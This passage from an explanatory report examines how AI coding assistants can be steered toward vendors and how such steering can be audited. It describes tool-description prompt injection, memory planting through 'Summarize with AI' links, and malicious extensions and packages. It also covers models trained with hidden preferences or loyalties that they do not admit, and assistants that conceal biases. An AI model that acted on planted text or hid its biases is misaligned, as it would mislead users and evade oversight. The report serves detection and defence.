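*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who adds one malicious tool to a large collection without knowing which other tools or which model the agent uses. GPT-4o chose the malicious tool for 96.43% of targeted requests in a collection with 199 harmless tools, and for 85.14% in one with 9,650. Claude 3 Haiku was generally the most resistant of the eight models tested, but the attack still succeeded against it at least 70% of the time.

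None of the five defences that Shi and colleagues tried was good enough. One detector missed about 86% of the planted descriptions when it was set to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of harmless ones. Newer models are vulnerable too. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) reports attack success rates of up to 92.13% on GPT-5.

Blankenstein and colleagues propose taking the final choice away from the model. A smaller model first identifies the tools that can do the job, and the system then picks one of them at random. In their tests, the smaller model almost never let through an unsuitable tool, and it kept 89% of the suitable ones. Vendors would gain little from flattering descriptions, but users would no longer benefit when one tool is better than the others. A malicious tool that looked suitable would still be picked some of the time, and a vendor could improve its odds by listing the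 same tool several times.

These experiments apply most directly to agents that choose from large directories of competing tools. If a Claude Code user has connected only one email vendor's MCP server, the agent may have no other email tool to choose, and the vendor's main advantage is then that the user connected its server.

A tool's description can also affect choices that don't involve that tool. Sneh and colleagues cite earlier work in which text from one MCP server changed how an agent used another server's tools. Shi and colleagues note that a server can change its descriptions after the user has approved it. A calendar server could therefore start out harmless and later add advice about email vendors, although none of these experiments tested that.

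### Extensions that editors recommend

Many programmers use coding assistants inside an editor and add features to it by installing extensions. The editors Cursor, Windsurf, Google Antigravity and Trae are all based on Microsoft's VS Code. They inherited its list of recommended extensions but use a different store, Open VSX, which lacked some of those extensions.

The Hacker News (2026) explains that the editors may recommend an extension when the user opens a certain type of file or when the editor detects a certain program on the computer. A developer with the PostgreSQL database installed could therefore see a recommendation for an extension that anyone was free to publish. This resembles the problem of invented package names, except that the names came from an inherited list rather than a model.

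The security company that discovered the problem registered the vulnerable names and published harmless placeholders under them. According to Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*, the PostgreSQL placeholder got more than 500 installations, even though it had no icon and its description said it was only a placeholder. This is good evidence that people trust their editor's recommendations, although we can't tell from an installation count why each person installed it.

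Aviatrix reports that the editors' developers began removing the recommendations, and that there was no evidence of malicious use at that point. But attackers have since exploited the same gap between the two stores. Pluto Security describes a campaign of 150 extensions that relies on people switching editors. When someone moves from VS Code to an editor such as Cursor or Windsurf and imports their extensions, the new editor downloads them by name from Open VSX. If the original publisher never claimed its name there, an attacker can claim it and upload malware under it. Open VSX shows a warning only on its website, so people who install from inside the editor won't see it.

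In these cases the editor picks the extension, and the language model plays no part. The extension can still affect the model later. Koi notes that extensions run with full access to the system, so a malicious one could edit a project's rules files as well as steal its passwords.

### Plugins that carry a vendor's advice

Vendors can also openly add their advice to an assistant through a plugin. Vercel offers one for Claude Code and Cursor that monitors the agent's file edits and terminal commands and adds relevant information about Vercel to the context window. It includes at least 47 skills, covering Vercel's hosting and its software for building websites and AI apps.

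The plugin is also active in projects that don't already use Vercel. On Hacker News, andrewqu, speaking for the plugin's makers, explained that it is always on once installed because they also want to help with new projects, such as an AI chat app. Someone who installed it for one Vercel project could therefore get Vercel's advice when starting another that has nothing to do with Vercel. Vendors have the most to gain from new projects, because the assistant hasn't yet chosen a host or a database.

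This is open promotion, since whoever installs the plugin knows it comes from Vercel, but they may still find it hard to tell which advice the plugin added during a session.

No study described here has measured how much the plugin changes how often agents choose Vercel. It may have little effect on hosting for JavaScript apps, where Claude Code already strongly favoured Vercel, but it could have more effect on file storage. A fair test would give an agent the same new projects with and without the plugin.

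According to andrewqu, the plugin also records the agent's tool calls and terminal commands anonymously unless the user opts out, and collects the text of prompts only if the user opts in. It asked for permission to collect prompts through what andrewqu called a "prompt injection approach", which andrewqu blamed on the limits of Claude Code's plugin system. Command records could help a vendor fix problems, but could also show which competing services agents install. The ToolTweak attack relied on similar feedback about agents' choices, though nothing suggests that Vercel uses its data this way.

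Anthropic puts tighter limits on the hints that command-line programs use to suggest their own plugins. Claude Code shows these suggestions only in interactive terminal sessions, and only if the plugin is from an official marketplace and company policy doesn't block it. In automated runs, it removes the hint. These rules don't limit what advice a plugin can give once someone has installed it.

### Recommendations saved in memory

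A vendor can also try to get its recommendation into an assistant's saved memory without asking the user to install anything, as the "Summarize with AI" links did. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in industries including finance, health, legal services and software. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to save.

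The links opened the general chat versions of Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, and Microsoft doesn't name any coding assistants among the targets. Copilot here is Microsoft's chat assistant, not GitHub Copilot, which writes code. A planted memory could still affect software indirectly, if a developer asked the chat assistant to recommend an email vendor and then told a coding agent to use that vendor.

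The 50 prompts also don't show how common the practice is. Microsoft found them by looking at links in email traffic, so it would have missed buttons on websites that nobody had linked to in an email. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the prompts changed a memory or a later recommendation. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had previously reported in its own Copilot.

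These links are easy to set up. One of the free tools Microsoft traced is an npm package that adds the buttons to a website. A web developer could install it as an ordinary sharing feature, perhaps with a coding assistant's help, without thinking much about what the buttons are meant to store in the memory of visitors' assistants.

Coding agents' saved notes would be a more direct target. A false note that a project has standardized on one email vendor could influence the choice each time the agent picked an email service. An attacker would first have to get the agent to save the note, for example by putting instructions in a document that it reads. Microsoft lists documents and web pages as possible ways to plant memories in assistants generally, but all the cases it describes used links.

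Users can inspect this kind of influence, unlike a preference in the model's weights. Microsoft says most assistants let people view and delete saved memories, and it recommends removing any that the user doesn't remember creating. This works best against obvious advertising. A note that a project uses a certain vendor may look like a colleague's decision, and if the assistant has already acted on it, the code will make the note look genuine.

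## Testing whether an assistant has been steered

Users can read a saved note that steers an assistant, but most kinds of steering leave only an ordinary line of code that names a vendor. Assistants pick some vendors more often than others even without steering, so an auditor has to collect many choices and test whether the assistant picks a vendor more often than it would without the suspected influence.

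### Setting up the runs

The auditor first needs tasks that several products could handle about equally well. If only one vendor can do the job, choosing it 100% of the time is not evidence of steering. Catal and colleagues gathered official documentation for each VIBench scenario to check that several companies offered a comparable service.

Requests should describe the job without naming a product. Lulla and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, set rules for this in a plan they registered before collecting any data. They plan to study when Claude Code and Codex install a package and when the assistants write their own code. Task wording can't name a package or hint at whether to use one. Co-authors who didn't write the task check it, and the team revises it until two review rounds in a row turn up no problems.

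The requests should also resemble what users type. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested models whose system prompts favoured a sponsor. Ten open models recommended the sponsored option 46.9% of the time on average, but only 1.0% when the user asked for a comparison. An auditor who asks for a careful comparison of email vendors could miss steering that affects users who just ask the assistant to add email.

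Each run needs a clean project, because agents copy what is already there. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents tasks with two equally valid solutions, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. With no relevant examples in the project, all four agents preferred the same solution to each task. When the existing code consistently used the other solution, the agents used that one in 359 of 360 runs. These were choices of coding style, but a vendor's package left over from one run could easily have the same effect on the next.

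Ong and Vikati reset the project's files after every prompt. Lulla and Zhang plan to start each session in a fresh container, a sealed-off software environment, so that installed packages disappear too. That should also remove any notes the assistant has saved outside the project folder.

Auditors should check that the assistant had the inputs they meant to give it. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models with web search to recommend professionals such as estate agents. The first 600 requests to OpenAI went through a connection that couldn't search the web, so Żatuchin had to repeat them all. Even then, 23% of OpenAI's answers cited no source. Auditors should also check that the agent loaded any skill being tested, because it may never load one that is installed.

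### Recording what the assistant chose

The auditor should take the choice from the code and the installation log, since an assistant's stated recommendation often differs from what it uses. Lulla and Zhang will look for install commands and for the lines that load packages, and will note whether the code then uses each package. They will also measure how much the agent tells the user:

coverage = packages used and named in the reply / packages used

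If an agent uses three new packages and mentions two, its coverage is 67%.

Two VIBench researchers separately labelled which vendor each of 400 code samples used and disagreed on 27, so an auditor who uses their automatic method should check it against a new sample.

Some runs produce no choice. Ong and Vikati couldn't identify a main pick in 357 responses, and in 38% of those Claude Code had asked the user a question instead. If a new version asks more questions, a vendor's share of the remaining picks can change without any steering. An auditor should therefore report a vendor's share of all runs as well as its share of identified picks.

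### Choosing a baseline

A pick rate of 60% means little until the auditor has something to compare it with. The usual options all have blind spots:

| Baseline | What it may wrongly flag | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | A product that is better or suits the project | Steering that lifts a poor product to an equal share |
| Market share | New products, and products whose users publish little code | Steering toward a vendor that assistants would otherwise underuse |
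| Unaffiliated models | Harmless differences in training or ability | Anything that affects all the models, such as planted web pages |
| An earlier version of the assistant | Newer training data or a real improvement in a product | Steering that had already begun |

Lulla and Zhang reject equal shares as a baseline because it assumes every package is equally suitable. A comparison with market share would have flagged the low pick rate of Microsoft's Azure, and a comparison with an earlier version would have flagged Claude Code's move from Prisma to Drizzle, though probably neither was steering. VIBench's unaffiliated models disagreed, so it is better to compare against several and report the results for each separately.

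The best baseline is the same version of the assistant, tested on the same day without the suspected influence. An auditor can remove a skill or a web page, but nobody outside the company can remove something from a model's training. If the suspected influence comes from training, an auditor can combine two of the weaker baselines. Suppose a vendor's pick rate rises by 12 points between two versions of an assistant, and by 10 points in unaffiliated models over the same months. Most of the rise probably has a shared cause, such as a better product, which leaves only about 2 points to explain.

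### How many runs an audit needs

Small tests can make random variation look like steering. If p₁ is the pick rate without the suspected influence and p₂ is the rate with it, the number of independent runs needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a rise from 30% to 40%, this comes to 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 350. The software package *evalci* (2026) offers a similar calculation for comparing models.

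Claude Code took 88 seconds on average to answer Ong and Vikati's prompts, which gives an idea of the time involved:

| Change in pick rate | Runs in each group | Time for both groups, one run at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 40% | About 350 | 17 hours |
| 30% to 35% | About 1,400 | 3 days |
| 30% to 32% | About 8,400 | 17 days |
| 1% to 3% | About 760 | 1.5 days |

An auditor can run many sessions at once but has to pay for them. If assistants set up thousands of projects, being chosen two percentage points more often could be worth a lot to an email company, so steering can be profitable and still too weak for most audits to detect. Steering of the same size is easier to detect for a little-known vendor, because rates near zero vary less by chance.

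An auditor who tests 20 vendors separately at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if nobody has steered the assistant. Standard corrections for this, which *evalci* includes, require stronger evidence for each vendor.

### Why repeated runs count for less

These numbers hold only if the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one prompt usually aren't. A wording that leads an assistant to choose Resend once will probably do so again on the next run. The auditor then learns more about that prompt but little about email requests in general.

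The usual correction is the design effect, explained in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026):

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per prompt, and ρ measures how alike the answers to one prompt are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different prompts) to 1 (always the same). Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs. Żatuchin collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a ρ of 0.258. The design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only about 407 independent ones.

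More repeats can't make up for too few prompts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that repeated runs of one item are never worth more than 1/ρ independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same item. In one of its tests, models judged each item ten times, and the ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

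With Żatuchin's ρ, repeated runs of one prompt are worth at most just under four independent runs. To get the equivalent of 350 independent runs, an auditor would need about 142 prompts run five times each (710 runs) or about 95 prompts run 50 times each (nearly 4,800 runs). The value of ρ could be higher or lower for coding assistants, so an auditor should estimate it in a small trial first. Lulla and Zhang plan to run one of their projects five times for this reason. If all five runs agree in at least 80% of the settings, they will run everything else only once.

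It helps to run the same prompts with and without the suspected influence, because the auditor can then compare the results prompt by prompt. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and excessive agreement in Gemini models, the 8,830 responses carried about as much statistical information as 1,716 independent ones, so the published margins of error were about 2.3 times too narrow. A prompt-by-prompt comparison still supported the paper's main finding of a difference between generations of the model.

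### Finding the cause

After finding a difference, the auditor can remove one input at a time and repeat the test. The auditor can switch off web search, temporarily remove skills and rules files, clear the assistant's memory, and disconnect MCP servers, which removes their tool descriptions from the context window.

This example and its numbers are invented. A company notices that its coding assistant often chooses Vendor X for email. An auditor writes 400 different requests and runs each one once in every setup.

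| Setup (invented data) | Runs that chose Vendor X | Pick rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 184 of 400 | 46.0% |
| Web search off | 180 of 400 | 45.0% |
| Memory cleared | 182 of 400 | 45.5% |
| MCP servers disconnected | 176 of 400 | 44.0% |
| Skills removed | 124 of 400 | 31.0% |
| All four removed | 120 of 400 | 30.0% |
| All four removed, one email skill put back | 178 of 400 | 44.5% |

Removing the skills lowers the pick rate by 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 22. The 2-point drop after disconnecting the servers could easily be chance, since its interval runs from about −5 to +9. The last row shows that one email skill accounts for nearly all of the 15-point drop, so the auditor can read that skill's file and find out who published it.

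Putting inputs back is as important as removing them. If a skill and a saved note both recommended Vendor X, removing either one might change nothing, because the other would still be there. If the skill instead told the agent to read a web page that recommended Vendor X, removing either the skill or web access would end the effect, but neither would cause it alone.

The system prompt is harder to test, because users usually can't remove the text that the maker puts there. An auditor can run the same model in a neutral harness, as Catal and colleagues did with OpenCode, but this also changes the tools and the way the agent works. If the model picks Vendor X 30% of the time in several harnesses, the preference probably comes from the model. The auditor would then need to compare it with other models or earlier versions to judge whether 30% is unusual.

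Some inputs have such a large effect that a short test is enough to detect it. When Zhu and colleagues added a rule that contradicted the existing code to the agents' instruction file, the number of runs that followed the rule and worked correctly rose from 0 to 117 out of 120.

### Scanning skills

Scanning a file is much cheaper than running hundreds of sessions. Liu and colleagues tested scanners on malicious skills only, but *MalSkillBench* (2026), *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) and *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) also measured false alarms:

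| Test | Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MalSkillBench* | Sentry, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| *MalSkillBench* | Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| *MalSkillBench* | Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| *MalSkillBench* | VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco, default | 91% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco, with a language model | 85% | 67% |
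| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Cisco, local | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |

The scanners that catch most malicious skills also flag a lot of harmless ones. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 skills in a directory are malicious. At the rates in the first row, Sentry's scanner would catch 98 of them but also flag about 2,300 harmless skills, so only about 4% of its warnings would be right.

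Results also depend heavily on the test. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) introduced SkillFortify, a scanner that caught 92.6% of the malicious skills in the paper's test and flagged none of the 270 harmless ones. The harmless skills were artificial and contained nothing suspicious, whereas real skills often run programs and connect to the internet for good reasons. The paper says that real skills would be a harder test.

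All these figures are for malicious skills. For a skill that merely favours a legitimate email company, comparing how often the assistant picks that company with and without the skill is a more direct test.

### Finding planted documents

*When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that answers corrupted by planted documents often look more confident than normal ones, so low confidence is not a reliable sign of steering. The paper instead examines how the model distributes its attention across the retrieved documents, because it tends to concentrate on the planted ones. Users of commercial assistants usually can't see these attention patterns.

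*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a method meant to detect an attack and identify the answer the attacker wanted. With the small model Phi-4-mini, it detected more than 90% of attacks while wrongly flagging just over 10% of clean cases. That false alarm rate would be a nuisance for a coding agent that searches often.

Another approach is to start from a suspicious answer and look for the documents behind it. In the main tests of *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), this method missed fewer than 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.7% of the others. But somebody must first suspect the answer, and people have little reason to suspect a recommendation for an email service that works. The tests used attacks that push a model toward a particular answer to a question.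 A planted review of an email vendor may be harder to tell from an honest one, because both can recommend the same vendor.

### Detecting undisclosed advertising

Researchers have also trained detectors to find advertisements that a model has blended into its answers. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested whether such detectors still work when advertisers change their style. They trained the detectors on a public collection of answers from search assistants, some with inserted advertisements, and then had language models write subtler advertisements.

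A small detector caught 93.8% of the advertisements in the original style, but only 62.7% of subtle, factual ones written by newer models. The best detector caught 98.9% of the subtle ones and flagged about 0.2% of the answers without advertisements. Unlike the small detector, it labels individual words, so it can mark where the advertisement is.

That is a strong result for chat assistants, but coding agents can promote a vendor without writing about it. The detectors were trained on promotional text that a model had added to an existing answer, whereas a steered agent might only run a different install command.

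### Looking for preferences inside the model

If a preference comes from training, there may be no suspicious text to find, and asking the model about it is unreliable. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined whether models mention the biases that affect their answers. On one task, they mostly didn't, either in their reasoning or in their answers. On another, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but still gave biased answers.

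*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI agent can uncover hidden behaviour. The researchers trained 56 models to behave in ways the models wouldn't admit to, such as subtly promoting themselves or favouring Russia's interests. The agent had ten guesses per attempt, and an attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the suspect model. Its best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%.

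Access to a model's internals may help more than those results suggest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used this access to push models toward honest answers and raised the success rate from about 43% to between 83% and 91%. But it tested only two groups of models, both of a type that Sheshadri and colleagues found easier to audit.

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to favour the soft drink Fanta when someone asked about drinks and to behave normally otherwise. An automated auditor that didn't know what to look for found the hidden preference in 33% of its sessions.

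The researchers then attached a small trainable component to the original Llama model and trained it to imitate the suspect model. The component was too small to copy every difference, so it mostly learned the strongest and most consistent difference, the preference for Fanta. The resulting model brought up Fanta so readily that the auditor found the preference in every session. The method worked less well on a Qwen model, where detection rose from 8% to 47%.

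This method requires the original model and the suspect model's output probabilities, and outsiders often have neither for a commercial assistant. It would suit a company that had hired a contractor to adapt an open model and wanted to check the result.

Vendor preferences are easier to look for than most hidden behaviour, because an auditor can list the products that compete for a job and test the assistant on that job directly. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors without access to a model's internals detected a hidden loyalty only if they already knew whom it favoured, and rarely even then. In a coding audit, preferences that appear only under narrow conditions are hard to detect, as with the single-project attack by Schuster and colleagues.

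### From a difference to intent

Suppose an audit finds that a new version of an assistant chooses Vendor X 10 percentage points more often than the old one, while other companies' models haven't changed. The developer may have made a deal with Vendor X. It may also have trained the model on newer code, or with an AI judge that happened to score Vendor X higher. All three could produce the same pick rates, so running more sessions wouldn't show which was the cause.

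Documents could help show whether the maker meant the assistant to favour Vendor X. A contract under which the maker is paid for each new customer would show a motive, and one that requires the maker to give Vendor X the default position would show a plan. Neither would prove that the maker steered the assistant. Dated copies of the system prompt might show a new line favouring Vendor X, and the auditor could remove that line to measure its effect. The maker may still have added it for a technical reason, such as fewer failed installations, and internal messages or test results could confirm or contradict that explanation.

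Training records can show who supplied the examples and what instructions the graders received. An instruction to reward answers that use Vendor X would be strong evidence of steering. But Parikh's results suggest that a preference for Vendor X could have been trained in even if the records never mention it. Talaei and colleagues trained their model to prefer Fanta using text that had nothing to do with drinks.

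Intent is easiest to establish when someone has planted text, because the goal may be written in it. The instructions in the "Summarize with AI" links, for example, are hard to explain as an accident. But a link doesn't show who at the company knew about the instructions.

Outsiders can read the skills, rules files and tool descriptions on their own machines, but the maker holds the training records and any contracts.

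## Checks before a package or service is adopted

A company can protect itself by checking each package or service before adopting it, without having to find out whether anyone has steered its assistant. Many software projects publish records of where their software comes from, and an assistant could read these before installing anything.

### Whether assistants check for themselves

*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) tested whether assistants check software before installing it. The study used nine copies of each of six research projects, three from supercomputing and three from quantum computing. One copy was unmodified. Four each added one kind of record: a list of the software's components, a signed release, a signed statement of how the software was built, or a list of the project's official channels. Two had a signature or build statement from the wrong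 issuer, as a forged release might. Of the last two, one had all four records and the other had contradictory information about the project.

Shan registered the design and analysis in advance, then ran 1,920 trials in which Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite or the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had to install one of the copies. In only 9 trials (0.5%), all using Sonnet, the assistant opened one of the records before deciding whether to install. In three of those nine, Sonnet never installed the software, because it ran out of turns or gave unreadable output. No assistant ran a command to verify a record in any of the 1,920 trials.

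More capable models did no better in a smaller supplementary test. Claude Fable 5 opened a record in none of its 50 trials, GPT-5.6 in none of 72 and Kimi K2.6 in one of 72. But about half of these trials used the unmodified copies, which had no added records to open. GPT-5.6 had only 36 trials with records, so its true rate of opening them could plausibly be almost 10%.

In half of all trials, the assistants needed approval before running each command. A script granted every request, and the assistants opened records in 3 of 960 main trials with approval and 6 of 960 without. Having to ask didn't make the assistants more careful, but the trials didn't test what would happen if a person sometimes refused.

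Research software is also an unusual sample. In earlier work, Shan checked 30 such projects by hand and found that two had signed releases, one had a build statement and none had a component list. The assistants in the new study installed from a local copy instead of fetching a package by name. They also had no internet access, so 1,214 of 1,779 installation commands failed. An agent adding an email package to a web app works in quite different conditions. Still, the unclaimed packages that Schneier describes reached large companies through coding agents, so careless installation isn't limited to research software.

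### A check outside the model

Shan recommends building verification into the harness. Bagmar and Saraf tested such a check in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026). They first hid attacks in ordinary setup instructions. Assistants usually caught obvious misspellings of package names, but most would install from an untrusted source.

Security prompts helped only with the danger they named. Telling three Codex models to examine sources raised their detection of one hidden source from 0% to 93%, but the models still installed a version with a known vulnerability every time. With a prompt about versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused that version in 10 in 10 runs, up from 2 in 10.

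Bagmar and Saraf wrote a small program that intercepts Python install commands and checks the package's name, age, source and known vulnerabilities. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks it was designed for. Its name and source checks also wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages because their names resemble those of other packages. The false alarm rate could be higher for obscure packages, and attackers who know the checks could try to evade them.

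The automatic check missed one attack, an error message that suggested a real but unrelated package. Nothing was wrong with the package itself, so the check had nothing to flag. Every assistant refused to install it because the suggestion came from an odd place. An automatic check and a sceptical model can therefore each catch attacks that the other misses.

### What the usual safeguards cover

| Safeguard | What it checks or limits | What it can miss | Evidence discussed here |
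|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved packages | Whether someone has accepted the package | A malicious new version of an approved package | Advice only |
| Lockfile, which records exact versions | Whether later installs match the first | A bad first choice, which it preserves | Advice and past incidents |
| Waiting period for new releases | How long a version has been public | Malware that nobody has noticed yet | Review of ten past attacks |
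| Signature or provenance record | Who signed the package, or where it was built | Malicious code from a compromised project | Past attacks, and Shan's finding that assistants ignore the records |
| Isolated installation | What the installer can reach | Harm when the program later runs with real keys | Advice only |
| Human approval | Whether a person allowed the action | Anything the person doesn't notice | Automatic approvals only |

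### Malicious packages with valid provenance

On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, which makes JavaScript tools. According to the project's security advisory (OSV, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx*, 2026), the attacker planted code in a cache that TanStack's release process later reused. That code took a temporary credential that npm accepts as proof of TanStack's identity. Installing an affected version ran a program that stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys, and spread through the victim's own packages.

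The packages had valid provenance records. SLSA (2026), the project behind the standard for such records, confirms that the records correctly named TanStack's repository and release process. An assistant that verified these records would have found nothing wrong.

Several reports said the packages met SLSA's third build level, which requires a build system to keep builds from interfering with each other. According to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance reaches only the second level, and a system meeting the third would have blocked this attack. But even the third level shows only that the system faithfully built the package from its source code, not that the source code is harmless. npm's *Generating provenance statements* likewise warns that provenance doesn't guarantee a package is free of malicious code.

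In another case like TanStack's, someone used a compromised maintainer account on June 1 to publish more than 30 malicious Red Hat packages. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the packages passed every trust control.

Provenance is still useful against impostors, because they can't produce a record that names the real project's repository. But the link between a package and its repository can be flawed. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that npm's trusted publishing system identified repositories by name instead of by a permanent ID. This left more than 1,500 packages open to attack until GitHub fixed the flaw on October 2.

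### Waiting before installing

A waiting period would probably have stopped the TanStack attack. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, an outside researcher spotted the malicious versions within 20 minutes. Since April 2026, the package manager pnpm has refused versions less than 24 hours old by default. Robert notes that npm has a similar setting, but it is off by default.

Nesbitt (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten prominent attacks. Eight of them had less than a week to do damage, so a seven-day wait would have blocked most of the ten. This is encouraging, but the review covers only attacks that people eventually caught. A wait also gives no protection against an invented package name that an attacker registered months ago.

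Adventures in Nodeland reports that during the March attack on the Axios package, a process for signing OpenAI's desktop apps downloaded the malicious version, so the company had to replace its signing certificates. OpenAI blamed a reference that wasn't fixed to an exact version and the lack of a waiting period for new releases.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates. Only 135 of them (about 9%) adopted its waiting period for new releases in the ten months to April 2026, most often choosing seven days. Dependabot has since made three days the default. But the wait applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes, so a coding agent can still install a brand-new package with its own command.

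The main drawback of waiting to adopt new releases is that fixes arrive later. insanitybit (2025) objects that waiting delays security patches as well as ordinary bug fixes, and doubts that it is effective. Dependabot exempts security updates from the wait to avoid delaying them. LWN reports another complaint, that people who wait are letting others take the risk for them. That complaint is weaker when researchers inspect new releases, since they can warn users before anyone falls victim.

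### Isolation and human approval

An isolated installation runs in a container or virtual machine without the developer's files and keys. The malware in the TanStack packages would have found little to steal there. The installer still needs access to the package registry, because most of the failed installations in Shan's study happened when containers couldn't download other packages the project needed. The app will eventually need its real email key, and a malicious package could steal it then.

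npm 12's block on installation scripts is a milder form of the same idea. It has a cost too, because GitHub (2026) notes that it also stops packages that need to compile part of their code until a developer approves them. The project saves these approvals in a file, so colleagues don't have to repeat them.

Human approval works only if people read what they are approving. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI ask permission before starting helper programs that a project supplies. Each uses a single dialog, which in most cases defaults to "yes". People who see many such requests may develop approval fatigue and start accepting them automatically.

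Careful review takes a lot of time. Bloom Security, which sells protection against these attacks, told Adebayo that agents directly install two or three packages a day on a developer's machine. At five minutes each, reviewing three a day would take more than five hours a month, and would still leave out the packages that those packages bring in. *Study warns AI software recommendations hide growing risk* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the average application in one set of audits used 1,180 open-source components, 64% of which came in through other packages.

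### Why a costlier vendor passes

Suppose an assistant picks an email vendor that charges $90 a month when another would do the same job for $20. The more expensive vendor's package has the right name, a valid signature and no known vulnerabilities, and it has been public for years. Every safeguard in the table above could work perfectly, and the company would still pay $2,520 more over three years.

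Security checks test whether a package is genuine and safe, but the harm here comes from choosing it over a cheaper one. Mitchell lists the evidence that the security company CleanStart wants organizations to require before they adopt software: identity, origin, provenance, integrity, security, maintenance and policy. Only policy could cover price, and only if the organization has a purchasing rule. An approved list could make things worse, because once the costlier vendor is on it, people might not review the choice again.

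### Measures against commercial steering

An instruction file can name the services the project requires, such as its email vendor, and tell the agent to ask before adding any other paid service. Naming the service was the most effective prompt that Zhang and colleagues tested, and the agents in the study by Zhu and colleagues nearly always followed a rule in the instruction file. Neither study tested such a rule against a skill that recommends a different vendor. The rule should also be specific. If an assistant ignores versions when told to examine sources, it probably won't compare prices when told to choose "trustworthy" packages.

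A company could enforce its rule with a program that runs before each command. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, a commentary named after Bagmar and Saraf's paper, Vaughan (2026) suggests this for security checks. Vaughan notes that Codex's version checks only terminal commands, not the files the agent has already written. It could therefore miss code that contacts a vendor's service without installing a package. Someone also has to choose the vendors and keep the list up to date, which is hard for a beginner.

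An easier check for beginners is to ask the assistant to compare the options before it writes any code. *Just Ask for a Table* found that this almost eliminated recommendations of the sponsored option, but it didn't test what agents install. VIBench found that giving agents a list of alternatives didn't reliably spread their choices more evenly across the options. A steered assistant might also leave a strong rival out of the comparison or pick criteria that favour the vendor it is steered toward, so the user should check the main prices on the vendors' own sites.

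A second assistant from another company might catch an omission, but Armature found that assistants often disagree even when nobody is known to have steered them. Investigating every disagreement would take too long for minor packages, but could be worthwhile for a database or payment service.

Teams can also record why they chose a service, who decided, which alternatives they considered and the price at the expected volume. This takes a few minutes and won't prevent a poor choice, but it lets colleagues revisit the reasons when prices change. If someone plants a memory in the assistant that the project has standardized on a certain vendor, a colleague can check the record for that decision. A person should confirm the recorded reasons, since an assistant's stated preferences often differ from what it uses.

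Developers can also make a vendor easier to replace, though this does not prevent steering. For example, an app can send all its email through one function of its own, so that only that function contains the vendor's code. If this takes three extra hours to build and would save 15 hours in a later move, it saves time on average when the chance of moving is above 20%. The app may have to give up features that only one vendor offers, and the team would still have to move its records to the new vendor.

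Recording reasons and keeping code replaceable are ordinary good practice, but no study described here has measured how much either reduces the harm from steering. Applying all four measures to every package would slow work down and probably bring back approval fatigue. Most packages are free and fairly easy to remove, so automatic security checks may be enough for them. The extra effort makes the most sense for services that charge every month or hold the company's data.

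## What the law says about undisclosed steering

If a vendor paid for a coding assistant to choose its product, whether anyone broke the law depends mostly on what the assistant's maker told users and, in the European Union, on whether the developer was buying as a consumer or for a business. No court or regulator appears to have decided a case about undisclosed steering by a coding assistant, so lawyers have to reason from cases about advertisements, review sites and search engines.

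### Paid placement without disclosure

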